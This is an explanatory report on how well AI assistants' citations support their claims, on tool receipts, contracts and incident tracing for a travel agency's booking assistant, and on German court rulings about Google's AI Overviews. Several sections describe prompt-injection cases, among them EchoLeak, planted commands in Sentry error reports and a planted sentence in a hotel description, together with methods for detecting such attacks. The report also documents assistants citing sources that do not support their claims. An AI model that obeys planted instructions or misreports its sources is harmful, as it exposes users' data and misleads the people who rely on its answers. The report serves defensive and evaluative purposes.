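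Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because each question asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work, and all four products have changed since.

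The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claim. Some were irrelevant. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

### Three measurements of Google's AI Overviews

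AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, studied them at the request of *The New York Times*, and the press covered the results in April 2026. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews gave the correct answer to a short factual question, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited.

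In the study's comparison of just 158 questions, the share of correct answers without full support rose from about 42% to about 60% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported this rise as 37% to 56%, but those better-known figures are shares of all overviews, including incorrect ones. Accuracy also rose, from 89% to 94%, so the newer model was right more often but gave readers less evidence to confirm its answers.

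Two academic studies found very different rates. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions for which doctors had written marking schemes. In all three studies, language models did most of the checking and people checked a sample.

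| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claims checked | 4,876 | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Text compared with each claim | The exact passages Google linked to | The full text of all readable pages the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
| Claims the sources supported | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1%, or about 56.7% after correction |

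Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any cited page, while Webb would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was two paragraphs below the linked passage. Agnoli and colleagues used an older, public version of Oumi's checking model and found it too strict. It disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the people found support that the model had missed. The corrected figure accounts for this strictness, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be between 45.3% and 68.6%.

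The questions also contribute to the difference, though their subject alone doesn't explain it. Health had the best support of any topic in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%. But their health questions were trending searches and produced only 74 overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and often described a personal situation. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which wasn't in any of the pages it cited.

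In Xu and colleagues' test, 11.0% of claims failed, most of them because the cited pages didn't contain them. For 2.7% of all claims, at least one cited page contradicted the claim, and for another 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other. The researchers' software couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%.

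Some of the failures came from pages that had changed. Weather sites had updated their forecasts by the time the software fetched the pages, so correct temperatures looked unsupported. Room prices have the same problem. If the traveller opens Hotel A's page an hour later and sees €155, they can't tell whether the assistant misread the price or the hotel raised it.

Support rates also leave out claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of statements in the overviews they studied were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no sources at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), so readers more often had nothing to check when an error could do more harm.

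### Assistants that search for themselves

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to 2026 models from the same four companies. Only 1–2% of the links cited were invented, so these assistants did well on the first of the three tests.

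They did much worse on the second. Only 30–46% of claims had support from the citation directly after them. Some others had support from a citation elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only from search results that the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the assistant had cited or retrieved.

A tool that is itself an AI system adds another place where citations can go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through a research system in which several AI agents pass notes to each other. In one case, an agent took figures from several documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't contain them. The coordinating agent then copied the figures and the citation into the final answer. Because the answer matched the first agent's note, comparing the two would not have revealed the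 error.

### Supported answers can still be wrong

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's statements were supported and how it scored on the doctors' marking schemes (a correlation of 0.01), though they had expected better-supported overviews to score higher. Overviews without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those with them (39.2%). One reason may be that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for leaving something out, and a citation can't show what is missing. If Hotel A's listing allows refunds only until the day before arrival, the assistant can correctly cite it for "refundable" and still mislead the traveller by omitting the deadline.

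Claims do seem to be more factual when a citation supports them. Amani and colleagues had language models rate how factual each claim was, and ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when nothing did. How often an assistant cites sources is a less useful guide to its accuracy. Among the six models compared in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%, while GPT-5 cited them second most often but ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Six models are too few to rule out a connection, but a deployer shouldn't choose an assistant by how many links it shows.

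Xu and colleagues scored the reliability of websites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the results on the first page. The top three search results, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that for health questions, the overviews relied more on commercial publishers and less on government and academic sites than the top five results did. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's quality was largely independent of whether it supported the overview's claims, so limiting an assistant to respected sources won't ensure that it reports them correctly.

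### Citations raise trust, and few people check them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the software replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

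Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, a citation added 0.39 points and making it random took away 0.27, so a random citation still added about 0.13 points. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but an effect this small could be due to chance.

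The chatbot wrote its answer first, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations weren't sources for the answers. Participants still gave higher ratings because of these links.

Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and about 42% of participants did so at least once. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citation (7.55 against 7.73), which suggests that checking can remove the undeserved trust. Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked gave lower ratings in general, though existing doubts may have led them to check.

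Counting a hover as a check is generous, because a link's address doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. There is less data on what people open in everyday use. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. The experiment didn't measure visits to the overviews' own sources. Agnoli and colleagues, citing the Pew Research Center, report that users rarely check an overview against its sources.

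If 1,000 travellers received a false refund term with a citation and behaved like Ding and colleagues' participants, about 98 would look at the cited address. Those who then opened the hotel's page might find the same false term there. Checking a source can show that the assistant misreported it, but users need a second source to find out that the first is wrong. A Munich court has considered the argument that users can check answers themselves, but whatever its weight in law, the agency can't rely on travellers to find its errors.

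### Receipts for tool calls

A link can't tell the traveller what a private database returned at 14:05. Basu's "tool receipts" address this by having software record each call as it happens:

1. The software that runs the tools makes the call, so the model has no part in creating the record.
2. The software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names or prices. It adds hashes of the request and the result, and signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
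3. The model receives the result and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and marks each claim by type, for example as a direct result, an inference or a statement that the tool found nothing.
4. A checking program compares each claim with its receipt.
5. The user sees the answer with a trust level, ranging from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

If the booking tool returned two refundable hotels and the assistant reports three, the program detects the mismatch. It also detects when the assistant cites a call that never took place, or reports that nothing was available when the tool had returned rooms. The program can't reject every claim missing from the result, because an assistant may draw a sensible conclusion, such as that a hotel near a motorway could be noisy. The marks show the user that this is a conclusion.

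Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative caught 68%. Detection rates for the six types of error ranged from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. These rates average 87%, but each type was equally common, so the average should be about the same as the overall 91%.

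Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones, and a receipt can miss a misleading paraphrase. The models followed the instruction to mark their claims only 85–92% of the time. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both that number and the key facts. The method also needs software that controls the tool call. When another company's agent does the work, the system has to fetch the cited pages again, which takes up to half a second.

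The larger limit is that a genuine receipt can contain false information. If the booking tool wrongly marks Hotel A as refundable, the receipt records "refundable", the assistant repeats it, and the program finds a match. In Basu's test, 98.7% of "Fully Verified" claims were correct, and most of the errors came from the tool. That rate depends on how often the simulated tools made mistakes, so it would be lower with a less reliable booking company. Basu acknowledges that a dishonest tool provider could use the label to make false data look trustworthy. "Matches the booking company's record" would be a more accurate label than "Fully Verified".

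### What a source notice should contain

The agency's software has most of what the traveller needs, so it can print a short notice beside each important claim:

| What the traveller needs to know | In the hotel example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant looked it up | Checked today at 14:05 | The record of the call |
| What the tool returned | Refundable until 3 May | The tool's own field, not the model's summary |
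| Who wrote it | Terms written by Hotel A | The label on that field |
| Who supplied it | The booking company's name | The agency's list of connected tools |
| What the assistant added | "Probably quiet" is the assistant's inference | A comparison of the answer with the result |
| Whether anyone has confirmed it | Not confirmed with the hotel | The agency's own records |

The software should write the notice because a model can get its own sourcing wrong, as Gemini did when it credited broadcasters with claims it hadn't taken from them. The label on the refund field can be the same one the agency's software uses to decide which actions to allow.

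A notice beside the claim is better than a list of sources at the end, because a list doesn't show which source belongs to which claim. A list also easily fills up with pages the answer never used, as with Perplexity's nine VRT links. Inline notices make the text longer, though, and a wrong one is more misleading because it is attached to a particular statement. The agency could keep them for prices, dates and refund terms, and put other results the assistant consulted behind a link. Ding and colleagues found that five links produced no more trust than one, so their results give no reason to add links for reassurance. People shown five were more likely to look at any of them (58% against 25%), but they also had more links to hover over.

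The notice should name both the hotel and the booking company, because either could have caused an error. A traveller who sees only "Source: Hotel A" will blame the hotel for a term that the booking company failed to update, while one who sees only the booking company's name won't know that it passed on the hotel's own words. The notice also affects the reputations of the companies it names, so the booking company has its own reason to want it to be accurate. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

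The notice also has to distinguish "no" from "no information". When a Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity about an alleged gesture by Elon Musk, Perplexity found nothing about it in the broadcaster's coverage and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made the gesture. A booking assistant makes the same mistake if it treats an empty refund field as "non-refundable". It should tell the traveller that the booking company gave no refund terms.

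Sources sometimes disagree. For example, the booking tool's refund field may contain "yes" while the hotel's full terms rule out refunds. The assistant can choose one answer or show both. Models rarely mention a problem unprompted, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. But showing every discrepancy would make the important ones harder to notice, and a traveller doesn't need to know that two sites spell the hotel's name differently. A workable rule is to show a conflict when it could change what the traveller pays or whether they can cancel. In the refund example, the assistant should report both terms, say who supplied each, and advise the traveller not to count on a refund until the hotel confirms it.

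## Dividing duties by contract and tracing a fault

A source notice shows the traveller which companies supplied the refund term, but not who will cover the €420 if the term was false or who has to correct it before the next traveller asks. Those responsibilities depend first on what the companies promised each other in advance, and then on whether anyone kept enough records to find out what went wrong.

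### What the published terms promise

Anthropic's *Software Directory Terms* bind developers who submit a connector to its directory. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, last updated in December 2025, bind anyone who creates a ChatGPT app, even a private one. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, has terms for "grounding", its name for basing an answer on results from Google Search or Google Maps. Here Google runs both the model and the tool.

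| Question | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's apps | Google's search and maps results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises accurate results? | Nobody expressly; the developer promises that what it tells Anthropic is accurate | The developer promises not to deal with users in a "false" or "misleading" way | Nobody; Google warns that output may be inaccurate |
| Who compensates whom? | The developer compensates Anthropic | The developer compensates OpenAI | Google compensates the customer, for intellectual property claims only |
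| Who handles security reports? | The developer must accept reports from anyone and investigate them with reasonable care | The developer must promptly tell OpenAI about flaws and breaches it discovers | The grounding rules cover display and storage, not security reports |
| Who can remove the tool? | Anthropic, at any time and for any reason | OpenAI, at any time and for any reason, subject to an appeal; the developer can also withdraw it | Google can suspend a customer it suspects of breaking certain rules |
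| What is left to the user or customer? | Checking an unlisted connector's permissions and watching for odd behaviour | Knowing and trusting the service, reading its terms, and answering for actions taken through it | Deciding whether an agent suits the job, what it can access and how to supervise it |

OpenAI's terms come closest to a promise of accuracy. Developers promise that their app's responses comply with the terms, which forbid false or misleading dealings with users. A wrong refund field could breach that promise. But the same clause bans deception and harassment, so it may be meant for dishonesty rather than honest mistakes. The booking company also makes the promise to OpenAI, not to the traveller.

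Under Anthropic's previous terms, developers promised only that they had the necessary rights and complied with the law. The current terms add promises to follow the directory policy, to have a privacy policy if the software collects personal data, and to provide accurate, up-to-date information. The last promise covers "any information you give us", which most naturally means the details in the submission, not every hotel price the tool later returns.

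The security duties complement each other. Under Anthropic's terms, the agency should have a working address for reporting a flaw, and under OpenAI's, OpenAI should hear about flaws the booking company finds itself. Neither set of terms gives a deadline for repairs. A developer that neglects its connector risks removal from the directory, which protects future users but doesn't help a traveller who has already paid.

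### How everyone disclaims the same €420

Suppose the traveller used the booking company's app inside ChatGPT, and the app wrongly returned "refundable". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that they use these apps at their own risk. Yet OpenAI does check apps before listing them. The booking company has promised to compensate OpenAI, but that promise gives the traveller no claim against the company.

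If the agency's assistant had found the refund term through Google Search instead, Google Cloud's warning about inaccurate output would apply, and separate terms would govern the linked web page. The agency would be "solely responsible" for its agent's actions. Anthropic accepts no obligation to monitor listed software, and under its terms a listing creates no partnership or agency relationship with the developer. Each company's terms leave the loss with someone else. Whether those clauses hold against a traveller who never agreed to them depends on the law.

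The developer's indemnity, a promise to compensate the maker, applies only once somebody makes a claim against the maker. The indemnity in OpenAI's terms covers claims "arising from or relating to" the app, including its responses. With wording this broad, OpenAI could argue that the booking company should pay even when the tool correctly returned "non-refundable" and ChatGPT told the traveller the opposite. The booking company would need a copy of its tool's result to contest that. If ChatGPT's mistake instead cost the booking company money, OpenAI's total liability to it under these terms would be capped at $100. The cap is $1,000 for merchants who supply product listings, and they must also indemnify OpenAI.

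A deployer can also take on the developer's role without realising it. OpenAI defines apps to include custom connectors that a customer creates in ChatGPT, and it holds the customer responsible for making sure the connected service complies. If the agency adds the booking tool to its own ChatGPT workspace as a custom connector, the agency itself may therefore have to compensate OpenAI for claims about the booking company's data.

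Google and OpenAI agree to cover business customers against claims that the output infringes intellectual property. Google Cloud includes its search and maps features in this cover, while OpenAI excludes infringing output that comes from a third party's content. Google's cover can lapse if the customer disregards source citations, which gives the agency another reason to keep them. The cover does not help with a false refund term, because such an error does not infringe copyright.

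### What the agency's own contract can add

Anthropic's *User terms* state that the company does not negotiate the directory terms for standard listings. The agency has a better chance of getting a useful promise from the booking company. Its contract could cover:

- which fields the booking company stands behind, such as price, dates and refund terms, and how current they must be
- who reimburses the traveller when one of those fields is wrong, and up to what amount
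- where to report a fault, and how quickly the booking company must reply and repair it
- how much notice the agency gets of changes to the tool, its ranking or its server
- how long both companies keep records of calls, and when each must share them

Reimbursement deserves the most attention. The booking company can require hotels to confirm their refund terms and can recover its costs from a hotel that got them wrong, while the agency may have no contract with the hotel. Because the booking company only passes on what hotels type, it could fairly ask to cap the amount, but it has weak grounds for refusing to reimburse, since it decides how often hotels must update their entries.

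A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get this promise, but it can estimate the cost of covering the loss itself. At the lower of the two error rates assumed earlier, 34 in 10,000 refund answers are false. If every false answer cost €420, the total would be €14,280, or about €1.43 per refund answer. The real cost should be much lower, because most travellers don't cancel.

### Six steps after a wrong answer

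Suppose the traveller cancels, Hotel A refuses the refund, and the traveller complains to the agency. The agency should work in this order, although it should disconnect the tool at once if the harm is continuing:

1. Preserve the tool result as the software received it. The agency needs the raw result, the arguments of the call, the time, the tool's definition on that day, the model's version and the answer the traveller saw. A hash of the result, made at the time, helps to show that nobody has edited it since.
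2. Repeat the call with the same arguments, and save the new result beside the old one. This needs the saved call and a note of whether the tool is safe to call twice. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a booking could reserve a second room.
3. Separate a wrong source from a wrong summary. The agency compares the saved result with the answer, and then with independent evidence of the hotel's terms on the booking date, such as a dated confirmation.
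4. Find the text that guided the action, if the assistant did something harmful. This needs everything the model read, in order and with the source of each part, including tool descriptions and any notes it had stored about the customer.
5. Notify the party able to fix the fault. The agency needs a current list of contacts, and should send the time of the call and the relevant part of the result without the traveller's personal details.
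6. Correct what users were told. This needs an index from each tool result to the answers that used it, so that the agency can find other travellers who received the same false term. Those who can still cancel or change their booking should hear first.

The third step narrows down who has to act:

| | The answer matches the result | The answer differs from the result |
|---|---|---|
| The result was true | Look for an omission, a misunderstood question or a later change at the hotel | The fault is on the assistant's side, with the agency or the maker |
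| The result was false | The fault is with the booking company or the hotel | Both sides have something to fix |

Repeating the tool call can mislead the agency. If the tool now returns "non-refundable", the booking company may have corrected an error, or the hotel may have changed its terms after the traveller booked. The new result can't show which happened, and it can't replace a missing record of the first result. The agency should also run the model several times on the saved result, because a model that misreads a field once may read it correctly the next time.

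The agency can't count on other companies' logs. Anthropic logs the parameters and responses of connector calls, but its user terms don't promise customers a copy or state how long it keeps them. Google keeps search grounding queries for up to three days for debugging, without linking them to the customer. If a traveller books in March and complains after cancelling in May, Google will no longer have the queries from the booking.

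Google's terms also restrict the agency's own archive. A customer may store the search-based answers it displayed for up to two years, but only to evaluate and improve how it displays them or to let users see their own chat history. For maps, Google Cloud allows 90 days for evaluating the display and six months for chat history. Customers may also keep search-based answers for the minimum time needed to comply with the law, but the search terms have no express exception for investigating a complaint, and they forbid customers to "analyze" the results. An agency using Google's results should get written permission in advance to keep incident records. It should also keep dated copies of the terms, because Google Cloud changed the rules for search results in February 2026 and again in April.

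### Finding the text that guided an action

Suppose an assistant reads two hundred hotel descriptions and then emails a stranger because of a sentence planted in one of them. Finding that sentence by rereading every description is slow, and it may look harmless. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLocate, a system that looks for the planted text by examining the model's internal workings.

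AttnLocate uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. It averages these weights within each layer and then combines the layers, emphasizing those about two thirds of the way through the model. A small neural network then marks where the text that guided the tool call begins and ends. The software looks up who supplied that text and whether the supplier was authorized to cause such a call.

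Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on ten model configurations, with instructions planted in tool descriptions and in tool results. It detected 93.4% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 6.7% of other runs. The text it marked had an average overlap of 0.743 with the planted instruction, measured as the length the two share divided by the total length they cover. If the planted instruction is 20 words long and the system marks 20 words starting three words too late, the overlap is 17/23, or 0.74, which is close enough for an investigator to find the right sentence.

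AttnLocate's main advantage over earlier methods was fewer false alarms. On one version of Qwen3-8B, it caught 92.7% of attacks with 5.6% false alarms, while TracLLM, which changes parts of the input to see what influences the output, caught 90.0% with 12.9%. LLM-Guard, which scans text for suspicious content, caught 51.3% and wrongly flagged 37.4% of the rest.

Detection was lower for longer inputs, falling from 97.2% for those of up to 256 tokens to 85.7% for those above 2,048, and the overlap fell from 0.81 to 0.70. False alarms also fell, from 7.1% to 1.6%. A list of two hundred hotels would be well above 2,048 tokens, so the average figures are probably too optimistic for the agency. The main results also come from detectors trained separately for each model and type of attack. When Gao and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B and moved it to other models and settings, its score for telling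 attacks from other runs dropped from 0.988 to between 0.859 and 0.921, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if the system runs all the time. If 10 out of 10,000 tool calls followed a planted instruction, a system with the average rates would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 670 other calls. False alarms matter much less after an incident, because the investigator already knows something went wrong and only wants to know where to look.

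AttnLocate needs access to the model's internal weights for each run, so an agency that reaches its model through the maker's interface can't run it itself, though the maker could offer it as a service. Otherwise, the agency can remove one passage at a time from the saved conversation, rerun the model several times in a test environment, and see which removal stops the harmful call. This is slower, and it can fail if either of two passages was enough to cause the call on its own.

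### Naming the agent and the step

When several AI agents share the work, the investigator also wants to know which of them failed and when, which researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. This error may occur long before any visible symptom.

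*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different definition, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Different parties can be at fault under the two definitions. Suppose a booking agent wrongly reports that Hotel A is refundable, and the agency's assistant pays without checking the full terms. Correcting the report would have prevented the failure, so the report is the decisive error under the first definition. But the assistant could still have checked the terms after receiving the report, so failure became inevitable only when it made the non-refundable payment. A contract that makes the party "at fault" pay should therefore define the term, rather than leave its meaning to the choice of tracing tool.

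Studies score fault-tracing tools in two ways, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Step accuracy requires a tool to name the exact step where the mistake happened, while agent accuracy requires only the agent that made it. If a booking agent acted in 10 of 20 steps and made its mistake in one, a tool that names any of those 10 steps gets the agent right.

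The standard test set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs with the decisive step marked, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). In the 2025 paper that introduced it, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right in 14.2%. An overview from August 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, still calls the step accuracy of even frontier models on this test "miserable".

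Newer methods try to give the judging model less to work out at once. AgentRx has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them and passes any violations to the judging model. AgenTracer trains a small model on about 2,500 failed runs in which the faulty step is marked. *DCFA* (September 2026) maps which steps depend on which others, because existing methods rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and get worse as the record gets longer.

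An agency can reasonably use such a tool to decide which steps a person should read first, but it shouldn't use one to decide who pays. All 184 runs in the standard set are known failures, so the test doesn't show whether a tool would also report a fault in a run where nothing went wrong.

### EchoLeak as a worked incident

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. An outsider could email instructions that Copilot could treat as its own when it processed the message, which could have exposed sensitive data from the Microsoft 365 services connected to the user's account. The Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

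Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, as Information Security Buzz reports, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said nobody had exploited it. For about four months before the fix, customers had therefore used a product with a flaw that Microsoft knew about. Earlier disclosure might have helped attackers more than customers, who could not have fixed the flaw themselves.

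The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the shared catalogue that security teams use to identify flaws. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, classes it as an information disclosure caused by "AI command injection". Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 7.5, or high. Both rated the risk to confidential data as high. Microsoft also assumed that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, but the institute assumed neither.

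The entry marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service" and gives no version number, so a company can't check its installed version against the record, as it could with ordinary software. It has to rely on Microsoft's statement that the repair was made. It also can't repeat the call after the repair, so it needs logs from before May to find out whether its data leaked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment in June 2025, within days of publication.

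Microsoft was clearly responsible for repairing EchoLeak because it ran the assistant, the email service and the file store. The travel agency's assistant combines services from several companies, so each could reasonably expect another to act first.

### Flaws that more than one company could fix

In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Companies had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but not yet for many of those it had disclosed privately.

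A missing fix doesn't show that a company refused to make one. When software built on a shared standard has a flaw, people disagree about whether to fix the standard or the product. Changing the standard could protect every product that follows it, while changing one product is faster and doesn't break the others. Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) describes this tension between MCP's design and flaws in practice as central to the debate among developers.

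In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues that the latest revision, from July 2026, shifts the enforcement of security from the protocol to developers and the systems at each end of the connection. A new policy on phasing out features keeps these changes in place until at least mid-2027, so a deployer shouldn't wait for a later revision to return that duty to the protocol.

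After the Sentry attack, in which coding assistants obeyed commands planted in error reports, Sentry and the assistants' makers could each have blamed the other. Sentry could label outsiders' text more clearly, and the makers could require approval before an assistant runs a command from an error report. Directory terms like Anthropic's would not settle who is at fault, because a tool provider arguably complies with the clause on security reports if it investigates such a report with reasonable care and concludes that the assistant should change.

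The agency's contract can require one named party to make a temporary repair within a fixed time, whoever turns out to be responsible, so that the agency doesn't have to wait for the fault to be traced. For a booking tool, the booking company could withhold the affected field. If it misses the deadline, the agency can disconnect the tool or have its own software remove the field from each result, and tell travellers to confirm refund terms with the hotel.

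## Who is liable in law for a wrong answer

The companies behind the hotel answer can agree by contract who pays whom, but the traveller is not a party to most of those contracts, so a claim for the lost €420 depends mainly on general law. Courts have only recently begun to apply that law to AI answers. Most claimants have been people or companies that an answer described falsely, and few have been people who, like the traveller, believed an answer and lost money.

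### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making several claims about two publishers (case 26 O 869/26). One is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, and the other is one of its companies. When people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, a search for the shop's name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and reported that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overview also tied the publishers to unconnected companies, accused them of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about it.

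The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. Three weeks after they filled it in, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with one of the other companies. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

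German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes a violation and someone who only contributes to it. A search engine that helps people find other people's pages is normally a contributor, and doesn't have to act until it receives a specific notice of an obvious violation. The court treated Google as directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. It summarised and weighed the search results in its own words and under its own headings. The court stressed "above all" that the overview contained claims that no linked page made. The source listed first was a law firm's warning about a different company, which didn't mention the publishers. The court attributed the text to Google because only Google controls the AI and its algorithms.

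The order is an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Whether Google was at fault did not matter, because this kind of claim only requires a company to stop the conduct. The claim also provides no compensation, so the ruling is less useful to the traveller than readers of the headlines about Google's liability might think.

The court refused some of the publishers' requests. They had not shown that the claim about working with a debt collector was false, and another sentence they objected to appeared in neither overview.

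### Why links and legal protections did not help Google

Google argued that the links show readers where the information comes from, and that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers might be able to check the sources, but held that this does not normally release anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers by holding a publisher responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even though readers could learn more from the article inside. The overview was complete in itself and had no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing it.

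The Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for other people's content that they store, until they learn that it is illegal. This didn't help Google, because it had done more than store content. Google also relied on the lighter duties that Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave search engines in 2018. That court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that an operator can't investigate pages whose authors it has no contact with. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone.

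They also pointed out that, under the lighter rule, nobody would be liable for a false claim that takes some work to disprove. Google would have to act only on obvious violations, and the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

The court suggested that the duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody complains, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether a deployer is liable for a false statement that nobody has reported.

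### The Berlin judgment on perfume imitations

Four days later another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a claim against Google (case 52 O 62/26 eV). A company in a perfume group had objected to answers in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a version of Google's search that answers questions and follow-ups. When users asked for "scent twins" of its brands, both features listed imitations and linked to sellers.

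The company relied on EU trademark law, under which a business uses a trademark only if it controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The court found that Google met neither condition. It thought an ordinary user understands the AI text as a summary of search results, even when the text doesn't expressly mention its sources. The content depended on what others had published, and the company had not shown that Google preferred its advertisers. The company's unfair competition claim also failed, because a search engine doesn't compete with a perfume seller and Google earned nothing from the links in the text.

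| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Two publishers that an overview tied to scams | A perfume company whose brands appeared beside imitations |
| Legal basis | A company's right to its reputation | Trademark and unfair competition law |
| False statements | The centre of the case | Not the issue |
| Relation to the sources | Key claims appeared in no linked page | The texts summarised other companies' websites |
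| How users understand the text | As a complete answer | As a summary of search results |
| Who determines the content | Google, through its AI and algorithms | The authors of the web pages |
| Failure to act on a complaint | The court took it into account | The company expressly did not argue it |

The two results are compatible, since a company can make a false statement without using anyone's trademark. But the reasoning behind them conflicts on how users understand the text and who determines its content. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, treats these as markedly different views of what a search engine does.

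Press coverage made the conflict look larger than it was. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the Berlin court gave Google only limited liability as an indirect contributor. The judgment doesn't go that far, because the perfume company chose not to argue that Google ignored a complaint.

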